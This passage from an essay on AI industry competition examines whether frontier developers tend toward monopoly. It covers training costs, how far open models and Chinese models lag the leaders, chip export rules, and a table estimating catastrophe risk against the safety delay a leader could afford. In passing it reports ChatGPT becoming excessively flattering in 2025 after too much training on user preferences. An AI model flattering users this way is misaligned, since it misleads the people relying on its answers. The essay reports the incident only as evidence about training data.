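Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion to run its models for customers, and $13 billion of revenue in 2025. If a second company trained its own model and took half the customers, the industry's total cost would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion. This is still technically a natural monopoly, since one company would always save the cost of a second training run. But the saving is small, and $13 billion of revenue would cover the running costs and eight separate training runs.

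The estimate of eight is too high because competition would lower prices, and the training figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and other research. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers were losing money, which they attribute to investment in growth. The sums have since become much larger, as Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power show. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI have both found investors willing to pay.

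Their stronger argument is that followers can match an existing model for much less than the first one cost to build, because training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and less than two years after its release DeepSeek trained a better model for a little over $5 million. The $5 million excludes research, but anyone who copies the method can skip most of that.

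At any given moment, a follower can also spend far less than the leader if it accepts a slightly weaker model, because performance rises slowly with computing power. Goldstein and Salib estimate that open models match the best models from about six months earlier.

They also doubt that a developer with many users can turn their data into a permanent advantage, as Facebook did with its users' connections. Developers now improve models largely by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. This requires engineers who can design good problems, and user data adds little. Too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when ChatGPT became excessively flattering.

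This argument's main weakness is that its evidence comes mostly from 2023 to 2025, when people did nearly all AI research. AI now does much of it. If a developer's best unreleased model makes its research 25% faster than everyone else's, a six-month lead grows by three months a year instead of shrinking. Followers could still catch up by copying published methods or learning from the leader's public models, so this doesn't guarantee a monopoly. But a monopoly is most likely to arise this way, and we can't learn much about it from the past three years.

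Goldstein and Salib also limit their argument to AI models, and accept that the markets for advanced chips and cloud computing look more concentrated. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, think parts of this supply chain are already monopolies or close to it. A company that controlled the supply of chips could decide which AI developers are able to catch up with the leaders.

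Goldstein and Salib suggest that today's market may be close to ideal, because a leader earns large profits for a few months and then has to innovate again when followers catch up. Even if they are right about competition, that isn't obviously good news for safety, because the cycle that gives customers better models is also the race that worries people concerned about catastrophic risk.

### The gaps at the end of 2026

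Recent results mostly support their view that no American company has a secure lead. In benchmarks Anthropic published with its latest models, Fable 5.2 beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 49.1% to 42.8% on one coding test and 69.9% to 65.5% on another. Google's Gemini 4 beats both models on a test of business workflows. Anthropic chose the tests, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on the benchmark index kept by the research group Epoch AI.

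Prices also show little sign of monopoly. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) when it first sold Mythos Preview, and it charges $8 for the more capable Mythos 5.2, a drop of 68% in under eight months.

Money and computing power don't guarantee a lead in AI. Meta is one of the most profitable companies in the world and has spent heavily on AI, but in November its Muse Wonder model scored 44 on the Intelligence Index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2. (Artificial Analysis hadn't scored Meta's strongest version, Muse Wonder Full.) In 2017, Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had far more computing power than any start-up, but Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

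Foreign AI developers already compete in the American market. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a congressional report on American businesses that use Chinese models with downloadable weights, such as Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These models are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The Republicans who wrote the report consider them a security risk and want to keep them out of federal contracts, but also warn that removing them later would take years.

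If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google merged tomorrow, businesses that already use Chinese models could keep using them. The merged company would be perhaps six months ahead of those models, and could raise prices or delay releases only as far as that lead allowed.

The US government is trying to lengthen the lead. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they couldn't import. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips rented abroad.

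That might be a smaller setback than it sounds. If each Chinese model matches the American frontier of six months earlier, and a new one arrives every six months, the best Chinese model is nine months behind on average. With a new one every year, it would be twelve months behind. This assumes that each release is as good as it would have been anyway, but with fewer chips it would probably be worse, so the American lead could grow by more than three months.

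### How much safety a lead can buy

Gan's model gives a rough idea of the value of such leads. The table covers the case where a single American developer uses its whole lead to delay and finishes just before its followers would have. The first and last two rows come from Gan's results, and the others are new estimates based on them.

| Delay | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
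| 23 days, the time between Mythos and the report on GPT-5.5 | About 73% |
| 6 months, the estimated lead over open models | About 60% |
| 12 months | 47% |
| 51 months, as under a common rule | 6% |

Six months would be well worth having on these numbers. But no developer today could delay for years, as in the last row, without losing its lead. The table is also optimistic because it ignores what the followers do when they reach the same point after spending less time on safety.

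An American monopoly would control when the strongest American models came out and who could use them. In April, it could have given defenders about six months with Mythos instead of three weeks, because there would have been no GPT-5.5. That is probably the most concrete benefit that supporters of concentration can cite from recent events. The monopoly could also restore the promise to pause without worrying about a domestic competitor, though it could still cite China as a reason not to.

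A single dominant American developer would not control models that people have already downloaded, or the falling cost of making new ones. It also would not control Chinese developers, who would have even more reason to hurry if one American company seemed about to win. The government can slow Chinese developers down by restricting chips, whether there is one American developer or five.
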